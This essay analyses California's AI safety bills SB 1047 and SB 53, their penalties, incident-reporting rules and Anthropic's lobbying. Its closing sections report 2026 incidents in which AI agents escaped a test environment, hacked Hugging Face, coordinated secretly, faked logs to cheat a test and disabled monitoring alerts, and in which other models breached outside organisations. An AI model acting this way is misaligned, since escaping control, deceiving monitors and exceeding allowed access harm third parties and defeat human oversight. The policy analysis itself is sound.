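According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the amended bill mainly added transparency to existing law. Transparency does little good if companies can lie about their plans, and the enrolled bill's penalty for lying was surprisingly weak.

The bill prohibited false or materially misleading statements about a safety plan only if they also violated California's competition laws or "any other provision of state law", so it did not make any new kind of statement illegal. The percentage penalties applied to a false statement only if it caused harm or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. If a developer falsely claimed to have run a safety test, and nothing had gone wrong, SB 1047 itself would normally have imposed no penalty.

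The Attorney General would still have had other options. An injunction could have forced the developer to correct the statement. California's unfair competition law, which the bill referred to, allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A false compliance statement might also have broken the existing law against submitting false documents to a public agency. Calvin said the amended bill relied on that law after lawmakers removed the reference to perjury.

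Anthropic had asked for more than this. In its July letter, it proposed keeping enforcement before harm for materially false statements about a plan, even if the statements broke no other law. It described false statements as the area where "proactive enforcement" should remain. The company proposed no new penalty amounts, so the existing percentages would presumably have applied. For a model that cost $200 million to train, the penalty for a first false statement could then have been $20 million.

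The enrolled bill left the state less able to punish false statements than Anthropic's version would have. On the plain meaning of the two texts, the difference is large, though Anthropic's letter was a list of requests, not a draft law, and legislators might have written the clause more narrowly.

The amended bill's penalties were also inconsistent. An auditor who deliberately lied in a report could be penalized even if nobody had been harmed, as could a cloud provider that failed to check its customers. A developer that punished a whistleblower faced a separate penalty under the state's Labor Code, which the law firm Perkins Coie puts at up to $10,000. But a developer that lied to the public about its safety plan had to cause harm or imminent danger before the bill's main penalties applied. Calvin explained the harm condition as a response to worries about premature enforcement. Those worries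 are a good reason for caution about inadequate plans, since people can disagree about what an adequate plan contains, but they don't justify leniency toward lies.

### A thin plan and a skipped test

The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical case. A developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a covered model. It publishes a thin safety plan whose only promised test is whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. It then releases the model without running the test, but nobody has yet been harmed.

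| | July text | Anthropic's version | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the thin plan a violation? | Yes, if it does not give reasonable assurance | No | Yes, if it falls short of reasonable care |
| Is skipping the test a violation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Largest penalty for a first violation | $20 million | $20 million, for the test only | None without an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
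| Largest penalty for a later violation | $60 million | $60 million, for a broken promise only | None without an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Could the Attorney General seek an injunction? | Probably | Probably, over the test only | Yes, over both |

These amounts apply if computing power was the developer's only cost apart from labour. They rise in proportion to that cost, so for a model that cost $1 billion, the maximum penalty would be $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

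Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sued over both the plan and the test. If a court had treated them as a first and a later violation, the penalties could have reached $80 million.

Under Anthropic's version, the thin plan would have been legal. The developer would have faced a penalty only because it promised the test and then skipped it. If the plan had promised nothing, the developer could not have broken it. Under Anthropic's shorter summary of its proposal, the developer could have skipped the test without penalty if it admitted doing so, but the detailed request better shows what Anthropic wanted in the bill.

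Under the enrolled bill, the Attorney General could demand the unredacted plan, and the next audit should reveal that the test was missing. The state could then ask a court to order the developer to run the test, improve the plan or stop offering the model in the meantime. If the developer ignored the order, it would be in contempt of court. But the developer would owe no penalty for what it had already done, only the state's legal costs if it lost.

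The Attorney General could try to show that releasing an untested model was itself an imminent risk or threat to public safety. That would be hard, because the best evidence about the danger would have come from the test the developer skipped. A developer that ran the test, got an alarming result and released the model anyway would be much easier to penalise.

A penalty that applies only after a catastrophe gives a developer much less financial reason to be careful. Suppose a developer skips a test that would have reduced the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A $20 million penalty then adds just $20,000 to the expected cost of skipping the test. Under the July text, the developer could have faced the full $20 million as soon as the state discovered the violation. Damages after a catastrophe would add to the cost under either text, but only up to what the company could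 pay.

SB 53 later allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation for a company that does not follow its own safety plan, even before any harm occurs, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026).

### Who else wanted these changes

Anthropic was only partly responsible for the amendments. In June, five weeks before Anthropic's letter, Wiener had promised the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that he would keep working on enforcement, whistleblower protection and the structure of the Board. He had also promised to place CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, within the state's university system, and the August amendments moved it towards the University of California. There is no sign in the committee's record that he had already decided to limit penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk.

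Calvin attributed the amendments to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, and did not name Anthropic. For individual changes his explanations were as follows:

| Change | Who or what Calvin said it was for | Did Anthropic request it? |
|---|---|---|
| No uniform pricing | Startups and larger companies | Yes |
| No Frontier Model Division | People worried about excessive institutional overhead | Yes |
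| $10 million floor for fine-tuning | Open-source developers | Yes, as part of a different formula |
| A company answers only for its own fine-tuning | Open-source developers | No |
| CalCompute moved to the University of California | Open-source and academic researchers | No |
| Penalties only after harm or with imminent risk | People worried about premature enforcement | Yes, with exceptions for lies and broken promises |

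Calvin did not attribute any of the changes to members of Congress. Criticism from California Democrats in Congress may well have added to the pressure on Wiener, but that is different from requesting a particular change.

The wording of the amendments is the best evidence of Anthropic's influence. The clause on the quality of safety plans closely follows Anthropic's letter, and the $10 million figure for fine-tuning appears in both texts. Several smaller changes, including the removal of perjury and of deletion as a named remedy, also match the letter's list. Other people could have made the same suggestions, but with so many matches, it is hard to believe the letter had little effect. Anthropic told Newsom that lawmakers had adopted many of its amendments.

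### How the requests fit the three readings

This comparison gives little support to the capture theory. Calvin reported that startups also complained about the uniform pricing rules. If so, the request to remove those rules is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to harm startups, though it had seemed to fit the theory. Anthropic's lower fine-tuning threshold for the cheapest covered models still fits.

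The self-protection reading is more plausible for the smaller requests. Anthropic's main argument was that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, but a company does not need to know that to report a stolen model within 72 hours. Nor does the argument explain why a contractor's employee should have less protection than Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic gave practical reasons for these requests, such as the risk of distracting people who were dealing with an incident. Those reasons are plausible, but a company that simply wanted fewer obligations would give them too.

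But self-protection does not explain why Anthropic would have kept large penalties for lies and broken promises when lawmakers were willing to drop nearly all penalties for violations that had not yet caused harm. A company that published a modest plan and followed it would have risked little under Anthropic's proposal, but still more than under the enrolled bill. The view that Anthropic's stance was consistent explains this better, because honesty about safety plans was part of what Anthropic called the bill's "safety core".

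Amodei's August letter weakens that point somewhat. He praised the amended bill for requiring companies to be honest about their plans, but did not mention that a developer could now lie about its plan with little risk of a penalty under the bill. He may have missed this, or thought that injunctions and existing law were enough. Still, all the specific flaws he listed were ways the bill might burden companies too much, and he left out one way it fell short of what Anthropic had proposed.

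On balance, the consistent-stance reading fits the main requests best and self-protection fits many of the smaller ones at least as well.

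## What SB 53 requires and how it compares with Anthropic's 2024 requests

SB 53 gave Anthropic most of what it had failed to get in 2024, but it left out liability, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. The process that led to SB 53 began with Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill decided which models to regulate. It selected them by their cost and computing power, but he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, without considering whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

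Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and he wanted clear and severe consequences for bad actors. He also accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing, as long as the law was based on evidence.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi wrote that the bill's safeguards mostly consisted of having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That is a fair description of much of the bill, but SB 1047 also had other important provisions, including a reasonable care standard, compulsory audits and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

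Newsom's complaint about size is hard to reconcile with the bill he signed a year later. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test, so the law still doesn't cover a small company with a dangerous specialised model. The duties changed much more than the coverage did. SB 53 has no standard of care, no Board of Frontier Models and no audits, and its penalties are far smaller. Perhaps SB 1047's heavier duties were the real obstacle in 2024, although Newsom didn't say so in his veto message. In his defence, a law that only requires disclosure leads the public to expect less safety, and so creates less false security.

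### The working group and Anthropic's statements between the bills

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Anthropic later recruited Cuéllar. The group published its final report in June 2025 and endorsed no particular bill.

Its motto was "trust but verify". Roughly, companies would choose how to manage the risks, and would have to reveal enough for other people to check on them. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a letter from the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, that picks out four of the report's recommendations:

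- companies should disclose the risks of their models and what they do about them
- they should disclose the results of tests done before release, including tests by outsiders
- they should have to report serious incidents, while users could report them voluntarily
- the law should consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct even if it breaks no existing law

The last of these went against Anthropic's July 2024 request for narrower protection.

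The group also warned against deciding coverage by developer size. It noted that small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models, and that a revenue test might also catch huge companies from other industries that were only trying out AI.

Anthropic kept arguing for a law after the veto. A month later, in October 2024, it published a case for targeted regulation, and it then responded to the working group's draft report. In July 2025, it published its own transparency proposal. A year earlier, it had presented transparency as the basis for a liability rule.

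### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the bill began as a statement of intent and then became a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing cluster carried over from SB 1047. The Senate passed that version 37–0 on 28 May.

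Wiener added the rules on safety plans, transparency reports and incidents in the Assembly that summer. The first version with these rules left the penalty amounts blank. The next version filled them in and added yearly independent audits from 2030. The auditors would have checked whether a company had substantially followed its plan. They would also have listed any parts of the plan that were too unclear to assess compliance.

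Lawmakers then narrowed the bill. They removed the audit requirement and raised the revenue threshold in one round of amendments, and made most of the other changes on 5 September.

| Subject | Summer 2025 text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue line for the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Safety plan | "Specific detail" on tests, safeguards and whether outsiders could reproduce the results | How the company "approaches" ten subjects |
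| Risk from models used inside the company | Published assessments | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| A model reaching a dangerous capability for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and board members | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
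| False statements | Prohibited | Prohibited unless reasonable and made in good faith |
| Updating which companies the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Highest possible penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

By contrast, one September change imposed a few duties on frontier developers below the revenue line. The bill's safety rules had not previously applied to them.

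The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). More senators voted against this narrower bill than against the May version. The Office of the Governor of California called the law a set of "commonsense guardrails" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Newsom also presented it as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

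### Who asked for the cuts

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote on 11 September that lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but did not say which group wanted which cut. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, thanked Wiener in a joint letter for reducing the detail required in safety plans and transparency reports, so they had probably asked for that change. They are unlikely to have asked for the higher revenue threshold, because they complained in the same letter that the bill leaves out small developers.

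Anthropic's influence is clearest on that exemption. Amodei said in October 2025 that the company had proposed an early version of it. There is no comparable evidence for the other cuts. The committee's analysis quotes Anthropic's support letter at length, and the quoted text requests no amendments, saying only that no major bill is perfect. A private request would not appear in a support letter, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic stayed out of the negotiations. Anthropic's 2024 requests were set out in a seven-page list that can be compared with the amendments to SB 1047, but no such document supports the claim that Anthropic weakened SB 53.

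The timing is still awkward for Anthropic. It endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last big round of cuts. By then it could see that the bill no longer included the audits or the $10 million penalty.

### Supporters and opponents

SB 53's sponsors were the Secure AI Project, Encode and Economic Security California Action. The last two had also sponsored SB 1047. On 9 September, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed the California Democratic Party, the state's federation of labour unions and the University of California among the bill's supporters. All eight listed opponents were business or industry groups, including the Business Software Alliance and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

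OpenAI and Meta were on neither list. This is weak evidence that they were neutral, because Anthropic was also missing, a day after it endorsed the bill. TechNet, which had represented all three companies in 2024, took the position "oppose unless amended" on SB 53.

The trade groups' joint letter made these main complaints:

- The law should cover risky models whatever the size of the developer. The groups quoted the working group's warning and its example of DeepSeek.
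- It should state that a developer has no duties for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified.
- Reports every three months on internal risks were unnecessary and might fall into the hands of hackers or foreign governments.
- Existing law already protected whistleblowers, and the phrase "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective.
- A penalty of $1 million for a paperwork error was excessive, and companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation.

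The first complaint counts against the regulatory capture reading. If Anthropic wanted rules that would burden small competitors, it should have made this argument itself, and it could have cited the working group's authority. Instead, Anthropic praised the exemption for smaller companies in its support letter. The demand to regulate them came from groups that opposed the bill, though it may have been tactical, since a broader bill would have drawn more opposition.

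### Which companies the law covers

A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. The definition refers to computing power the company itself has used or intends to use, so a startup that lightly adapts someone else's frontier model should not become a frontier developer. SB 1047 would have made some fine-tuners responsible once they used 3 × 10^25 operations.

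The heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a rich parent company can't avoid these duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

| Duty | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety plan | No | Yes |
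| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect certain whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
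| Face the law's civil penalties | No | Yes |

The penalty clause in the last row applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but owes no civil penalty under that clause. An employee it retaliated against could still sue it.

### What counts as catastrophic risk

The safety duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

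- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

SB 1047's limit for damage was lower, at $500 million, and that bill also covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

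The second item does not seem to cover an attack on a power grid that criminals plan with a model and direct closely throughout, because the model would be under meaningful human oversight. SB 1047 would have covered a mass-casualty attack on critical infrastructure if the model had given precise instructions. The summer text of SB 53 also included models that could "assist in a cyberattack", but lawmakers dropped those words on 5 September. Anthropic's July 2024 letter named large cyberattacks as one of the dangers that justified a law.

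The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and declines in share value.

### Plans, reports and whistleblowers

A large developer must publish a safety plan, follow it and review it every year. The plan must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it applies when that happens, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. In the Assembly committee's words, it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A company can change its plan at any time, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

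SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

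Companies also use powerful models internally before or without releasing them, for example to write code. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

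1. theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

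The whistleblower rules protect staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that making a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

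An engineer whose job doesn't involve safety incidents has less protection. General California law protects that engineer for reporting a violation, but SB 53 adds no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. The criticism is fair, because the person who notices a problem is not always the one whose job is to look for it.

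### Comparison with the July 2024 requests

SB 53 includes two of the three parts of Anthropic's deterrence model, published safety plans and state action against dishonesty, but leaves out the third, liability. It also follows many of Anthropic's detailed requests.

| Subject | Anthropic's request in 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | No new state division | None; existing agencies do the work |
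| Content of safety plans | Left to each company | Required subjects but no required standard |
| Publication | Redacted version, with a full copy kept for five years | Redactions allowed, with the removed material kept for five years |
| Penalties before harm | For missing or unimplemented plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | For missing documents, broken plans, false statements and unreported incidents |
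| Incident reports | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Who can blow the whistle | Direct employees | Only employees with certain risk duties |
| What they can report | False statements and breaches of the plan | Any breach of the law, and serious dangers that break no law |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Remove | None |
| Other grave harms | Remove from the definition | Not in the definition |
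| Federal activity | Exclude US military and intelligence operations | Excludes all lawful federal activity |
| Liability for a poor plan | Shared liability after a catastrophe | None |

SB 53 grants four of the five Anthropic requests that lawmakers refused in August 2024: the longer deadline for incident reports, no customer checks, the federal exclusion and the removal of other grave harms. The fifth request concerned what whistleblowers can report, and the law is still broader than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic's endorsement still listed the whistleblower protection among the bill's achievements, so the company had either changed its mind or decided that it could accept the rule.

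SB 53 probably never included new liability to the victims of a catastrophe. The official summaries of its successive versions describe penalties payable to the state and remedies for whistleblowers, but no new duty to compensate victims. If so, lawmakers had no such provision to cut in September, and nobody needed to lobby against one.

SB 53 preserves existing rights and remedies, so victims can still sue for negligence. A victim's lawyer might quote the bill's finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But the law omits the two things Anthropic's liability rule would have added: a direction to courts to consider the quality of a developer's plan, and a provision making it harder for a developer to blame a terrorist.

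### The thin plan under SB 53

The hypothetical developer from earlier published a thin safety plan for a $200 million model and skipped the one test it had promised. Its revenue is above $500 million, and nobody has been hurt.

A thin safety plan violates SB 53 only if it fails to address one of the ten required subjects, so a developer that covers all ten but commits to very little on each has probably complied. If the plan promises a test and the developer skips it, the developer has violated the law by not following its own plan, and the penalty can reach $1 million. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments in its transparency report. If it falsely claims there that it ran the test, the Attorney General can seek up to another $1 million.

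When a skipped test causes no harm, SB 53 is stricter than the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed, which had no penalty without harm or imminent danger. But SB 53 is much weaker than the version Anthropic proposed in 2024, under which skipping the test could have cost a developer $20 million.

The September amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, as the committee said, but they raised the limit for some less serious violations. In the summer text, the $10 million limit applied only to repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The limit was $100,000 for a knowing violation without such a risk and $10,000 for an unknowing one, and a first offender could avoid the $10,000 penalty by correcting the problem within 30 days. The final law replaced these tiers with a single limit of $1 million, with the penalty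 depending on severity. A developer that deliberately skipped a test without creating a material risk could therefore owe ten times as much under the final law as under the summer text.

The gap with SB 1047 is widest when something does go wrong, because that bill's penalties grew with the cost of the model.

| Computing cost of the model | SB 1047 as passed, first violation | SB 1047 as passed, later violation | SB 53, each violation |
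|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | $1 million |
| $200 million | $20 million | $60 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | $1 million |

Anthropic's annualised revenue was $7 billion in October 2025, or about $1 million every 75 minutes. A $1 million fine can still hurt a company's reputation, and a court might find several violations. But on financial grounds alone, a developer would not spend $20 million on a precaution to avoid a $1 million penalty, even if it were certain to be caught.

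A company that skips a test might not be caught. Without audits, the state would have to learn about the skipped test from a whistleblower, a journalist or the company's own reports. SB 53 relies heavily on companies' honesty and gives the state few ways to verify what they say. It also does not itself authorize the Attorney General to seek an injunction against an unsafe release, though other state laws might.

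### What Anthropic's endorsement left out

Amodei warned Newsom in August 2024 that transparency alone was not enough. SB 53 lets the state seek a penalty from a company that breaks its promises, but a company that makes weak promises and keeps them faces only public disapproval.

Anthropic (2025) did not repeat this warning or mention liability when it endorsed the bill. It asked for improvements in three areas. It worried that the threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to be able to update the rules.

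The last two requests are close to things lawmakers had removed three days earlier: the "specific detail" about testing, and the Attorney General's power to redefine which companies the law covered. They also reverse Anthropic's positions from July 2024, when it asked for less precision about tests and wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold for covered models, which would have left more models out. A company interested only in light rules for itself had no obvious reason to make these changes, so they are some evidence that Amodei meant it when he said stricter rules could make sense as the science improved.

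Anthropic also risked little by asking for the three improvements, since the session had less than a week left and its support did not depend on any of them. In 2024 it had withheld support until lawmakers made a bill lighter, whereas in 2025 it fully supported a light bill and left the strengthening for later. Critics who think Anthropic was protecting itself can reasonably point to that difference.

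Anthropic had also become more critical of the earlier bill. Its endorsement of SB 53 said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the 2024 effort, whereas in August 2024 Amodei had treated prescriptive standards as a risk that would probably not materialise.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 was a realistic compromise. Newsom had already vetoed one bill, Congress had passed nothing, and the new law would turn voluntary promises into enforceable ones. Anthropic would have gained little for safety by holding out for a liability clause that no version of the bill contained. Anthropic's silence about liability is harder to defend, because it could have endorsed the bill and included liability in its list of improvements without risking the bill's passage. Instead, it asked for more detailed disclosure, a year after calling liability the core of its approach.

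The omission matters because Anthropic's main argument for endorsing SB 53 was that, without it, competition could tempt companies to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The law does make it harder to cut back on disclosure, but a company can still cut back on safety if it rewrites its plan, publishes the new version within 30 days and explains why.

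## How SB 53 has worked since January 2026

Anthropic revised its safety policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect and dropped one of its best-known promises. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. California officials decided that the law did not require OpenAI to report its attack.

### What developers published

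Anthropic published its SB 53 safety plan, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the plan covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage or loss of control by AI systems. The plan also describes how the company tests models against tiers of dangerous capability, protects their weights and responds to incidents.

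Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the new framework, which is its compliance document for SB 53 and similar laws. The older policy remains what Anthropic calls "our voluntary safety policy" and sets out what the company thinks best practice should be.

SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks "its own frontier AI framework", so this separation may make promises that appear only in the voluntary policy unenforceable. The Attorney General could argue that they are enforceable, because the law broadly defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which describes the voluntary policy too. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies whichever document a company uses. Anthropic therefore could not legally lie about following its voluntary policy, but it could probably change the policy without involving the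 state.

Outsiders have had trouble telling whether companies follow their plans. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted this, arguing that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local, 2026).

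Official figures will not help much at first in judging how SB 53 has worked. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must publish yearly summaries of incident reports and whistleblower reports, without naming companies. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests.

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report is more favourable to the law. Ziosi and co-authors write that governments that regulate AI early may lock in policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for better laws later, and call it a critical first step.

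The law's main purpose is to gather evidence, and by that standard it still has large gaps. According to the report, California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The report also leaves open how detailed safety plans should be.

After finishing their work on the report, three contributors joined organisations with a stake in the law. Cuéllar went to Anthropic, adviser Dean Ball went to OpenAI, and Michael Chen went to the state office that receives incident reports.

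### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy also relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

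If the pledge appeared in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework as well as its voluntary policy, removing it would presumably have been a material change under SB 53, and Anthropic would have had 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. If the pledge appeared only in the voluntary policy, the law probably required nothing. Either way, Anthropic did not need the state's permission and did not have to replace the pledge with something equally protective.

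In December, Anthropic said SB 53 ensured that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies". Less than ten weeks later, it abandoned one of its commitments because of competition, but it did this openly, so the claim was literally correct. SB 53 may deserve little credit for the openness, since Anthropic had been publishing its policy since 2023, before any law required it to.

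Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53 as a protection against companies cutting back their safety programmes under competitive pressure. With the law in force, Anthropic weakened one of its own safety commitments, a change the law barely addressed.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence of the change itself. If it paused alone, less careful competitors might take the lead, and the public might be no safer. But that also makes a voluntary promise hard to keep when competitors haven't made the same one, which is a reason for the law to set a minimum for everyone. The liability rule Anthropic proposed in 2024 would at least have made weakening a plan somewhat riskier legally.

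### The break-ins of summer 2026

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

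OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills with reduced guardrails because it believed the environment was isolated. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the agents were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could communicate secretly, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

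Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributed the breaches to misconfigured tests that dated back to April. One model, Mythos 5, had released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

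Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident (the law's text is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The table shows how each applies to the two companies' disclosures.

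| Critical safety incident | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No: no reported deaths or injuries | No: no reported deaths or injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No: far below 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | No: far below the same thresholds |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No: OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt | No: nobody was reported hurt |
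| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable | Probably not |

The state was right about the first three. On the third, OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* links that condition to the bill's late amendments. A duty to report any serious loss of control would have covered the attack.

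The fourth is harder. Agents that fake their own logs seem to be deceiving the company that monitors them. SB 53 makes an exception only for an "evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive it, so the exception probably did not apply.

The remaining question is whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 does not specify how large an increase is material. OpenAI could argue that faked logs in an attack with limited damage reveal little about the chance of 50 deaths or a $1 billion loss. But SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and hundreds of agents had just done both, so there was at least a respectable case for requiring a report.

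Snow also announced the state's view before late August, when METR published its findings, the best public evidence of deception. OpenAI may have given officials more information privately.

Anthropic had a stronger case for not reporting. If a mistake in setting up the tests let its models reach real targets, the models did not need to deceive Anthropic to do so. Mission Local also concluded that SB 53 did not cover these breaches, or similar ones at Meta.

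A later disclosure fits the fourth definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press. If this happened during ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents used deception and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are confidential.

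An incident can involve a violation of SB 53 even if the company does not have to report it. The law requires a large developer's plan to cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI committed in its plan to particular safeguards against these risks and did not apply them, it broke the law whether or not the attack was reportable.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the incidents

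Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He also said events had vindicated the people critics called "doomers". He had an interest in saying so, since he wrote the bill and was running for Congress.

The text mostly supports him. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the bill's definition of a safety incident, which required no injury and made no exception for tests. The definition included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical controls. Both describe what happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's breaches probably fit the second, because a test setup that lets a model attack real companies has critically failed to control it.

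In each case the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. The definition seems designed to include near misses, but few would count if, as a developer could argue, a break-in only reveals a danger that was already there.

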